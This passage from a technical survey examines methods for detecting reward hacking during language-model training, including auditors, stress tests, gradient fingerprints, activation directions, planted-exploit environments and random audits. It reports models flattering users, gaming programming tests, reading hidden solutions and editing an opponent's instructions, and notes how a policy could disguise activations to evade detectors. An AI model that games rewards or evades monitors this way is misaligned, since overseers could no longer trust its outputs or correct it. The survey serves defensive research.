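The Auditor needs examples of both genuine responses and exploits. The genuine examples are preferred answers from the human comparisons, which the researchers also checked against a ground-truth measure for each task. The exploits are Hacker responses with a high value of $S=(1-C)\,G$. $G$ measures how far the response's reward exceeds the preferred answer's, and $C$ measures whether the response differs from the rejected answer in the same direction as the preferred answer does. If the rejected, preferred and Hacker responses score 1, 2 and 4, then $G=2$,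 and with $C=0.3$ the value of $S$ is 1.4. A high $S$ means the response scores higher than the preferred answer, apparently for different reasons.

In the second stage, the researchers freeze the Auditor and train an ordinary policy on the gated reward

$$r(x,y)\,A(x,y)^{\gamma},$$

with $\gamma$ set to 2 or 3. In a test on responses with similarly high proxy rewards, the Auditor's average score was 0.89 for genuine responses and 0.21 for exploits. With $\gamma=2$, responses with those scores keep 79% and 4% of their reward. The formula assumes positive rewards, because multiplying a negative reward by a small number would raise it.

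Beigi and colleagues tested the method on sycophancy, excessive length and gaming of programming tests, with Llama-2-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. In all nine combinations, it reduced hacking more than any other method they tried with reinforcement learning. The results for Llama-3.1-8B are typical:

| Training | Sycophancy | Helpfulness | Length in tokens | Test gaming | Correct programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
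| SFT only | 34.1% | 44.8 | 142 | 3.8% | 31.6% |
| PPO | 67.6% | 79.2 | 341 | 56.9% | 37.1% |
| PPO with KL penalty | 53.8% | 70.1 | 261 | 43.7% | 34.8% |
| InfoRM | 43.7% | 65.2 | 206 | 36.1% | 36.0% |
| Reward model retrained on Hacker data | 43.1% | 70.4 | 184 | 32.3% | 36.8% |
| Adversarial Reward Auditing | 36.4% | 78.6 | 157 | 18.4% | 38.4% |

The policy kept nearly all of PPO's helpfulness, while its sycophancy returned almost to the SFT level. The retrained reward model learned from the same Hacker data, so the 6.7-point gap in sycophancy shows that the Auditor adds something beyond the data. Test gaming was still almost five times as common as in the SFT model. InfoRM here is only the reward model with a bottleneck, so the comparison doesn't show how the Auditor would compare with a distance penalty.

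These results are encouraging for smooth exploits, since sycophancy is one of the hardest to detect as an outlier. But the Auditor is a trained classifier, and it succeeds partly because it has examples of exploits and ground truth for its genuine examples. Beigi and colleagues acknowledge that failures that point in the preferred direction, or that come from flawed preference data, may need other remedies. If annotators prefer flattery, a flattering response can have a high $C$ and a low $S$, and the Auditor may never receive it as an example of an exploit.

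### What the ablations show

Competition between the two models does seem to matter. When the researchers lowered the weight on evading the Auditor from 0.5 to 0.1, the Auditor's average AUROC fell from 0.82 to 0.75, and the final policy's sycophancy rose from 36.4% to 43.0%. Raising the weight to 1.0 lowered sycophancy slightly, to 34.9%, but reduced helpfulness by 4.7 points. Keeping only 250 old Hacker responses instead of 1,000 raised sycophancy to 40.7%, which suggests that the Auditor gets worse at detecting exploits that are no longer in its training data.

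The choice of negative examples also matters. Choosing them at random gave an AUROC of 0.58, barely better than guessing. Selecting them by excess reward alone gave 0.78, and adding the direction raised it to 0.82. Beigi and colleagues also built a test in which genuine responses pointed away from the preferred direction and exploits pointed toward it. The full Auditor still reached 0.79, so it had learned more than that one direction.

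The Auditor transfers poorly to unfamiliar exploits. When trained on either sycophancy or length, it recognized the other fairly well, with an AUROC between 0.75 and 0.77. Transfer to or from test gaming gave only 0.55 to 0.62. The Auditor might therefore do little to stop a policy that discovered an exploit unlike any of the Hacker's.

The accuracy figures also don't quite agree. For sycophancy, the paper reports an AUROC of 0.82, a false-positive rate of 6.8% and a miss rate of 8.6%. Those two error rates imply an AUROC of at least $0.932\times0.914\approx0.85$, so the figures must come from different test sets. The error rates probably come from the test on high-reward responses, whose genuine examples came from the same pool of preferred answers as the Auditor's training data. The exploits in that test came from a model, so the Auditor could do well partly by recognizing who wrote the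 text. It can't rely on this alone, because then the gated reward would hardly have changed how often the policy flattered users.

### Can a frozen auditor last?

Beigi and colleagues freeze the Auditor in the second stage to keep the reward stable. They argue that it will remain reliable because it has already faced a Hacker trying to evade it, which put more pressure on it than ordinary training does.

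The pressure isn't obviously milder. Raising $A$ by 1% increases the Hacker's reward by about 0.005. The same change increases the second-stage policy's reward by $0.01\,\gamma\,r A^{\gamma}$. With $\gamma=2$ and a proxy reward of $r=0.9$, this is 0.0007 at $A=0.2$, 0.0045 at $A=0.5$ and 0.015 at $A=0.9$. If rewards have the same scale in both stages, a policy whose responses already look fairly genuine gains up to three times as much as the Hacker did from making them look more genuine. Its KL penalty is also half as strong.

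One ablation provides indirect evidence on this. When the researchers trained the Hacker on the gated reward itself, its yield of verified exploits fell from 0.71 to 0.44. The gated reward does pull a policy toward good answers, as they argue, but 0.44 is still far from zero. They ran no ablation that trained the second stage for longer or updated the Auditor during it.

Evidence from other frozen scores is mixed. *Backpropagating Verifier Rewards Through Continuous Flow Language Models* (2026) reports a fast collapse on Game24, an arithmetic puzzle. The researchers optimized a model against a frozen critic, a network that predicts whether an answer is correct. Between iterations 250 and 1,500, the critic's score rose from about 3 to over 80, while the true success rate fell from 78% to 0%. A better critic didn't prevent this, but refitting the critic after every update kept its scores realistic.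 The training method sends gradients through the critic, which optimizes against it more directly than PPO would, so an Auditor would probably take longer to fail under PPO.

*Unlocking the Critic* (2026) reports the opposite result. In its experiments, a frozen critic was the only source of reward, and three runs of 310 to 378 steps stayed stable and matched training with a verifier. The critic's score was reduced to pass or fail, so the policy earned nothing extra for raising the score once an answer passed. The Auditor's gate is continuous, although it can't rise above 1.

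The closest comparison to an outlier detector is the simple classifier in Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal's *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026). They rewarded a policy for responses that the classifier couldn't tell apart from expert demonstrations based on eight features, including length. The demonstrations averaged 532 tokens.

| Classifier | Average length | AUROC, demonstrations against policy | Win rate against the original model |
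|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 1,480 tokens | 0.08 | 58.1% |
| Refitted during training | about 648 tokens | 0.54 | 85.8% |

The policy had started at 574 tokens and a win rate of 79.0%, so training against the frozen classifier made it worse. By the end, the frozen classifier rated the policy's responses as more expert-like than the real demonstrations about 92% of the time. The classifier had learned to score longer responses as more expert-like, and still did so when the policy's responses were almost three times as long as the demonstrations. When Wiliński and colleagues removed length from the features, freezing the classifier hardly changed the win rate (83.7% versus 84.6%).

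A frozen detector can keep working if none of its features offers an easy way to raise the score, but developers rarely know this in advance. Refitting helps when there is a trustworthy standard to refit to, such as the fixed demonstrations Wiliński and colleagues had. In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) collect new human preferences comparing the latest policy's behavior with a reference policy's before each repair. An Auditor refitted with $S$ alone would keep up with the policy's new responses but still miss exploits that resemble what annotators prefer.

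## Checks that add information an outlier score lacks

An outlier score can't separate an honest answer from a flattering one if both look equally ordinary in the detector's representation. To tell them apart, developers need other information, such as how a response's score changes when someone edits it, how the policy arrived at it, or whether it is true.

### Why a second source can succeed

Everitt and colleagues prove that a corrupted reward signal can't reveal its own corruption. In their model, a system moves between states, each with a true reward $R(s)$ between 0 and 1. It observes only $\hat R(s) = C_s(R(s))$, where the function $C_s$ describes how state $s$ distorts the reward. For every such world there is a mirror world in which the true reward is $1-R(s)$ and the distortion is $C_s^-(v) = C_s(1-v)$. The observed rewards are then identical:

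$$C_s^-\big(1-R(s)\big) = C_s\big(R(s)\big) = \hat R(s).$$

Suppose the true rewards equal the observed rewards in one world and 1 minus the observed rewards in another. A system that sees only the observed rewards behaves the same way in both worlds, so if it does well in one, it does badly in the other. For example, if a reward model gives a flattering answer 0.9 and an honest one 0.4, the true values could be 0.9 and 0.4 or 0.1 and 0.6, and no analysis of the scores can determine which.

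A learner can fail even when it knows that corruption is rare. Everitt and colleagues construct cases with at most two corrupted states in which even a learner designed to allow for corruption loses nearly all the available reward. With 100 states at risk, its average loss approaches 0.99 per step, out of a maximum of 1. The learner settles on the state that looks best, which may look that way because of corruption.

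It helps if the system can learn about a state's reward without being in that state. Suppose there are two states, each with a true reward of 0 or 1, and at most one gives corrupted information. A system that learns each state's reward only by visiting it, and observes 0 in the first and 1 in the second, can't tell whether the true rewards are (0, 0), (0, 1) or (1, 1). If each state instead gives information about both rewards, and that information indicates (0, 1) in both cases, those must be the true rewards, because at most one state is corrupt. In general, if at most $q$ sources are corrupt, a majority vote among more than $2q$ sources gives the true reward. One source known to be safe is also enough.

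This guarantee disappears if every source is corrupt in the same way. Five reward models trained on the same annotators' choices don't count as five sources, since any preference for flattery among the annotators would affect all five. Running a program on tests that the policy has never seen is a better second source, because convincing wording can't make a program pass.

### Editing the response and watching the score

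Akter, Shihab and Sharma (2026), in *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests*, get extra information by experiment. They edit a response's format while keeping its content, for example by turning paragraphs into bullet points. They also edit the content while keeping the format, by paraphrasing it or reducing it to its key information. A judge, usually another language model, scores all the versions. If $\Delta_{\mathrm{fmt}}$ and $\Delta_{\mathrm{cnt}}$ are the average drops in score over five edits of each kind, the test flags a response when

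$$G = \frac{\Delta_{\mathrm{fmt}}}{\Delta_{\mathrm{fmt}}+\Delta_{\mathrm{cnt}}+\epsilon}$$

exceeds 0.6, where $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Suppose a response scores 8.0, its reformatted versions average 6.5 and its reworded versions average 7.5. Then $G$ is $1.5/2.0 = 0.75$, and the test flags the response however ordinary it looks.

The ratio $G$ is supposed to lie between 0 and 1, but it can fall outside that range when rewording raises the score. In the paper's example of format exploitation, the drops are 0.31 and −0.12, so $G$ is about 1.6. With drops of 0.1 and −0.2, $G$ would be −1, and the response would pass even though its format had raised its score.

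The researchers tested the method on 1,200 human-labeled responses, together with two other detectors. One tracks the correlation between the judge's scores and human scores during training, and the other looks for correct answers with invalid reasoning. The paper's ablation study gives the full system a precision of 71.7% and a detection rate of 75.2%, which are more plausible than the headline figures of 74.2% and 78.6%. The headline figures are identical to those for the best of eight combinations of task and judge, and an overall rate can't equal the best when all the others are lower. Removing the stress test lowered the F-1 score from 0.734 to 0.694.

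Akter and colleagues then collected 150 examples of each of three exploits that don't depend on format. The table shows the share of each type that the detectors caught.

| Exploit | Stress test | Correlation tracking | All detectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Format-dependent | 76.4% | 48.2% | 79.1% |
| Confident false claims | 14.2% | 69.8% | 72.3% |
| Sycophantic agreement | 11.7% | 67.1% | 70.8% |
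| Invented citations | 18.3% | 71.4% | 74.6% |

A flattering answer is just as flattering in bullet points, so reformatting hardly changes its score. Correlation tracking does better because it uses human scores. With GPT-4 as the judge, the correlation between its scores and human scores fell from 0.84 to 0.61 over ten checkpoints, and the detector raised an alarm at the fourth. However, the paper's protocol makes most human labeling optional after an initial calibration, and updating the correlation requires new human scores. The method would also miss an exploit that people like as much as the judge does.

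### How the policy reached its answer

Many models write out their reasoning before answering, and it can look sound even when the answer came from a shortcut. In *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025) measure how much of the reasoning the policy needed. They cut the reasoning off at various points, force the policy to answer, and record the average proxy reward at each point. The score is the area under the curve of reward against the share of reasoning kept. A policy that solves the problem, earning nothing until it has 80% of its reasoning and the full reward after that, scores 0.2. A policy that copies a leaked answer might earn the full reward from 10% onward and score 0.9. They flag scores above the policy's average before reinforcement learning.

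The researchers planted loopholes in mathematics and programming tasks. In one mathematics task, the prompt contained the correct answer disguised as a problem number. In another, the verifier accepted any negative number, and some policies learned to reason normally and then put a minus sign in front of the result. To identify hacks that relied on the leaked answer, they replaced it with a wrong one and checked whether the policy still solved the problem.

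In the mathematics task with the leaked answer, this truncation test reached an F1 score near 1.0 on a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, while a 72-billion-parameter model that read the full reasoning reached about 0.7. On programming, the truncation test scored about 0.6, and a 32-billion-parameter model that read the reasoning scored below 0.1. The KL divergence and the length of the reasoning changed in similar ways whether or not a policy was hacking, so neither would have revealed the hacking.

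The truncation test works when cheating takes less reasoning than honest work. It is much less useful for questions that need little reasoning, because honest answers also come early. A policy can decide to agree with a user without any calculation, whether the user is right or wrong. A policy that hacks before reinforcement learning also raises the threshold, which makes later hacks harder to detect. The researchers expect penalizing the score in training would teach policies to hide the shortcut until the end of the reasoning, but they didn't test this.

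Wang, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints*, use the policy's internal computation instead. For each response, they calculate the gradient, which gives the direction in which to change the model's parameters to make that response more likely. They hypothesize that hacked and honest responses have different gradients even when the text looks similar. Full gradients are enormous, so they use small sets of added parameters $\phi$ in five layers, compress the result with a fixed random matrix $M$, and scale it to length 1:

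$$F(x,y) = \frac{M g}{\|M g\|_2}, \qquad g = \nabla_\phi\big[-\log \pi_\phi(y\mid x)\big].$$

The k-means clustering algorithm then sorts these "fingerprints" into two groups. A strong language model, standing in for a human expert, labels one group as the hacks based on the 16 responses nearest the centre of each group.

On logic questions from law school admission tests, where a policy can guess the right option, the method had an F1 score of about 80%. The truncation test scored about 60%, and a model reading the reasoning scored about 40%. On programming, the three scores were about 80%, 60% and 10%. GPT-5 assessed the reasoning to produce the true labels for the logic questions, so those results depend on GPT-5 recognizing bad arguments.

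The fingerprints became less reliable when more than 90% of responses were hacks, because k-means tends to produce groups of similar size. They might fail for the same reason when hacks are rare. A smooth exploit could also go undetected if the two groups differ in something other than hacking, such as the subject of the question, or if the model that labels the groups doesn't recognize the exploit as a hack.

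### Learning from labeled exploits

The gradient method needs 32 labels. With thousands of labels, a very small model can become a useful detector, as Belenky, Itria and Johns (2026) found in *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection*. They trained an encoder with only 14 million parameters on a laptop for 15 hours, using Terminal-Wrench, a collection of sessions in which AI agents work at the command line. The encoder converts each session into 128 numbers so that sessions with different labels end up far apart. The labels record whether the agent earned a reward, whether it hacked, and whether its prompt had told it to hack. A linear classifier then makes the final decision.

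On 690 sessions from tasks outside the training set, the classifier had an AUROC of 0.947 and caught 83% of hacks at a 5% false-positive rate. GPT-5.4, used as a judge, had an AUROC of 0.951 but caught only 71% at that rate, and cost roughly ten thousand times as much per session. If only 1% of sessions were hacks, though, only about one in seven sessions flagged by the classifier would actually be a hack.

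The detector depends heavily on the agent's account of its work. When Belenky and colleagues removed the agent's text and left only its commands and their output, the AUROC fell to 0.62. Retraining the encoder on sessions without the text raised the AUROC to 0.76, but the detector then caught only 23% of hacks at a 5% false-positive rate. The hacks it missed mostly consisted of commands for listing and reading files, which honest agents use too.

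Part of the full detector's success may also come from how the dataset was made. Its developers had a language model rewrite the messages in hacked sessions to remove mentions of hacking, but they didn't rewrite the clean sessions. The encoder could have learned to recognize rewritten text. That could explain why accuracy dropped so much without the text, but so could the loss of real information about the agent's plans.

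Researchers can also use labels to find a direction in a model's internal activations that is associated with hacking. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (Meek, Cox and colleagues, 2026) studied 103 sessions in which Qwen3.5-27B worked on programming problems with deliberately broken tests. The model could pass these tests only by cheating, and it did so in 42 sessions. Another language model labeled the sentences in which Qwen planned a hack and those in which it declined to hack.

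For each kind of sentence $C$, the researchers compared the average activation in those sentences, $\mu_r(C)$, with the average in the rest of the same session $r$. They averaged these differences over the $N_C$ training sessions that contained such sentences:

$$v_C = \frac{1}{N_C}\sum_r \big[\mu_r(C)-\mu_r(\text{not } C)\big].$$

The directions for hacking and declining had a cosine similarity of 0.35. The overlap may reflect the pressure to finish the task, since both decisions usually come near the end of the reasoning. A detector that used the hacking direction alone could therefore give honest refusals high scores. The researchers scaled both directions to length 1 and subtracted the declining direction from the hacking one, which removes what they share.

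Activations along the resulting direction $u$ tended to spike just before a hack, so an average over the whole session could hide the signal. The spikes also suggested a way to intervene while the model is running. If $p$ is the activation $h$ measured along $u$, and $\tau$ is a limit, the researchers replace $h$ with

$$h - \max(0,\; p-\tau)\,u.$$

With a limit of 2, an activation of 3 along this direction drops to 2, while an activation of 1 doesn't change. Meek and colleagues report that such interventions reduced hacking without large losses in capability, and that directions learned from programming also worked in other domains.

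The evidence comes from one model, and the labels are imperfect. The labeling model had an F-1 score of 0.784 against human labels of hacking. The method also needs sentences in which the model considers hacking, and a policy that has learned to flatter users may never produce any.

### Are classical detectors inherently insufficient?

In their survey of reward hacking, Wang and colleagues call classical anomaly detection "inherently insufficient" for modern language models. They use "classical" for methods based on simple states, how often those states are visited, or fixed rules. They argue that developers now have to analyze meaning and internal activations. They do not reject outlier detection in general, since they favorably describe Miao and colleagues' work on outliers in a reward model's representation and on energy loss.

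Older methods seem weaker, but they are not useless. In *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems*, Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2025) built six detectors for different kinds of hacking in games, simulated robots and other small environments. One flags unusual reward statistics, another flags scores far from the median, and a third flags unusual sequences of actions. On 2,156 episodes labeled by experts, they report AUROCs of 0.76 to 0.80 for these three, and 0.82 and 0.85 for two detectors that compare the proxy reward with the true reward. The comparison is loose because each detector faced a different kind of hack. Still, the gap is modest, and the two stronger detectors need the true reward, which developers of language models rarely have.

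Using internal activations doesn't guarantee an improvement either. On the 1,200 language-model responses used for the stress test, a detector that read them had an F1 score of 0.651, while a baseline using KL divergence had 0.652.

As the survey says, classical detectors can't handle many exploits in language models, and applying the same calculation to internal activations doesn't remove the main limitation. A detector that treats the whole SFT sample as normal will still miss most responses from an exploit that was already common in that sample, as shown earlier. A detector trained on labeled exploits can avoid this limitation by correctly flagging the bad SFT responses too. This gives the methods above that combine internal signals with labels an advantage over distance alone.

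Internal signals may also stop working if developers train against them. Meek and colleagues keep their detector out of training because capable models can learn to disguise their activations. The survey recommends tracking properties that are mathematically difficult for a policy to bypass, but the bounds discussed earlier don't show that energy loss is one of them.

### Planting exploits with a known answer

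Most of these tests rely on people or language models to say what counts as a hack. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by planting the exploits in advance. An agent plays a text-based game, such as Wordle, with access to a simulated file system. Depending on the game, the files might contain the solution, source code with an exploitable bug, or the instructions given to an opponent. Software records whether the agent uses the planted exploits.

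They tested 12 models on 21 games, with five runs of three consecutive games for each combination. On average, the models used a planted exploit in 17.2% of runs, but the rates varied widely by exploit:

| Model | Reads hidden solution | Exploits bug | Reads opponent's instructions | Edits opponent's instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0% | 28% | 2.9% | 2.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7.2% | 8% | 34.3% | 31.4% |
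| Grok 4.1 Fast | 56.3% | 32% | 25.7% | 0% |
| GLM-5.1 | 10% | 28% | 60% | 5.7% |
| Average of 12 models | 12.7% | 34.8% | 17.5% | 3.8% |

GPT-5.4 would look completely honest in a test that used only hidden solutions. The individual figures are imprecise, since its 28% for bugs is seven of 25 runs, but a model's behavior with one exploit is clearly a poor guide to its behavior with another. In smaller experiments, Roth and colleagues also found that models generally hacked more often when the games were harder, and that explicitly forbidding hacking reduced it but didn't eliminate it.

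Developers could use such environments to measure exactly how many hacks a detector misses, which is hard to do with natural exploits. The results would apply only to the exploits they thought to plant. The software also counts a hack whenever the agent reads the hidden solution, even if it opened the file by accident and then solved the game honestly. For flattery, the nearest equivalent is to ask a question with a known answer and have the user suggest a wrong one. This measures how often a model agrees with checkable mistakes, but it provides no correct answer to compare against when a model praises a mediocre poem.

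### Reconstructing what training rewarded

If nobody knows which exploit to plant or label, comparing the policy with its starting model can provide clues. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, use samples from both models to reconstruct the reward that would explain the difference between them. For each prompt, they take one response from the trained policy and $K$ from the starting model. They then train a new reward model $\tilde r$ to pick out the trained policy's response, giving response $i$ the probability

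$$\frac{e^{\tilde r(x,y_i)}}{\sum_{j=0}^{K} e^{\tilde r(x,y_j)}}.$$

If three responses from the starting model score 0 and one from the trained policy scores 2, this probability is 71%. If training worked ideally, the best $\tilde r$ equals the original reward divided by the KL penalty's $\beta$, plus a constant for each prompt. The reconstruction doesn't require the original reward model.

Beigi and colleagues next split the reconstructed reward into many features, only a few of which are active in any response. They then calculate how much each feature adds to the reward for a small set of known hacks. They flag a feature if its contribution is positive and more than two standard deviations above its usual level.

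In tests that included excessive length and needless refusals, the reconstructed reward correlated with the original at about 0.89. The flagged features identified hacked responses with AUROCs of 0.86 to 0.91, compared with 0.58 to 0.79 for thresholds on the proxy reward.

This approach suits smooth exploits because a policy that agrees with users more often than before will reveal a reward for agreement, even if each response looks normal. But a perfect reconstruction would only reproduce the original reward, including its mistakes. Someone still has to decide whether the reward for agreement was deserved, and the method flags the feature only if the known hacks include examples of it. Beigi and colleagues acknowledge that different rewards can explain the same policy, so a feature that looks important may not be the one that training rewarded.

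### Estimating exploits before they become common

It is better to find an exploit before training spreads it, but direct sampling is slow when an exploit occurs once in a million responses. EleutherAI, a nonprofit AI research group, tried importance sampling, in which researchers start the model's reasoning with text that tends to lead to an exploit, let the model finish, and correct for how unlikely the model was to write that opening itself. For an opening $z$, the correction is $p(z)/q(z)$, where $p$ is its probability under the model and $q$ is its probability under the process that supplied it. If an opening is 1,000 times less likely under the model than under that process, and half of its completions are exploits, it contributes an estimate of 0.05%.

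The corrections become extreme if the openings are unnatural, so the researchers fine-tuned a copy of the model on exploits without reasoning, then had it generate its own reasoning on new attempts. The resulting openings were far more probable under the original model than openings written by Claude or taken from an unrelated model.

They tested the method on GPT-OSS-20B while fine-tuning it to exploit flawed tests for programming problems, and compared the estimates with the rates they measured by ordinary sampling:

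| Checkpoint | Estimated exploit rate | Measured exploit rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0000003% | 0.029% |
| 15 | 0.000005% | 0.45% |
| 44 | 1.2% | 6.6% |
| 100 | 110% | 44% |

The first estimate is about 100,000 times too low, and the last is above 1, which is impossible for a probability. The early estimates were wrong mainly because the method looked for the wrong kind of reasoning. At checkpoint 15, 62.5% of exploits came from reasoning that contained no words such as "cheat" or "bypass", compared with 16.7% at checkpoint 44. Early exploits mostly looked accidental, and the model seemed to pursue them deliberately only later. A detector that looks for signs of intent could miss early reward hacking for the same reason.

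The trend in the estimates was more useful than their size. After a few early checkpoints, it predicted which types of exploit would later exceed a rate of 10%, with an AUROC of 1.00. But there were only 16 cases, and most of the task was to distinguish a model trained on exploits from models trained on other data. EleutherAI describes this as unrealistically easy. The experiment also used supervised fine-tuning, so it doesn't show whether the trend would predict exploits that a model discovers on its own during reinforcement learning.

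### Random audits

A random audit doesn't require exploits to be unusual, deliberate or already known. Someone draws responses at random and checks them against the best available evidence. If an exploit occurs in a share $e$ of responses, the chance of meeting it at least once in $n$ checks is

$$1-(1-e)^n.$$

For a 95% chance of sampling at least one response that contains the exploit, you need to check about $n = 3/e$ randomly chosen responses, where $e$ is the fraction that contain it. An exploit in 10% of responses takes 29 checks, one in 1% takes 299, and one in 0.1% takes 2,995. At five minutes per response, 299 checks take about 25 hours, which is practical before releasing a major model but not at every training step.

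These figures assume that the auditor always recognizes the exploit. If the auditor recognizes it with probability $s$, $s\,e$ replaces $e$ in the formula. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, evaluators approved about 65% of the trained model's wrong answers to reading questions. An auditor with the same error rate would need about 855 checks to catch an exploit that appears in 1% of responses. If the auditor rates the exploit as highly as the reward model does, $s$ is zero and no number of checks will catch it.

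An audit therefore works best as a second source in the sense of Everitt and colleagues. The auditor should have information that didn't shape the reward, such as the full source document, hidden tests or expert knowledge of the subject. An auditor who spends more time on the same incomplete evidence may only become more convinced by a persuasive wrong answer.

Auditors also wrongly reject some good responses. If they reject 1% of them, 299 checks will produce about three false rejections, so a single rejection is weak evidence of an exploit. A second auditor can check the rejected responses, or the developer can look for a shared pattern among them.

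Auditing some flagged responses and some random ones covers both exploits that the detector can pick out and exploits that it can't. Suppose 100 of 10,000 responses contain a smooth exploit, and a detector flags 1% of responses whether or not they contain it. On average, only one of the 100 flagged responses will contain the exploit, so reading them is no better than reading 100 at random. Either way, the auditor has about a 63% chance of seeing the exploit at least once. If the exploit is conspicuous, nearly half of the flagged responses can contain it, as in the earlier example with 90 real alarms and 99 false ones.

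Responses with high proxy rewards deserve extra checks, because training favors an exploit only if it earns reward. If the exploit appears in 1% of all responses but in 5% of the tenth with the highest proxy rewards, the auditor needs to check only 59 responses from that tenth for a 95% chance of seeing it.
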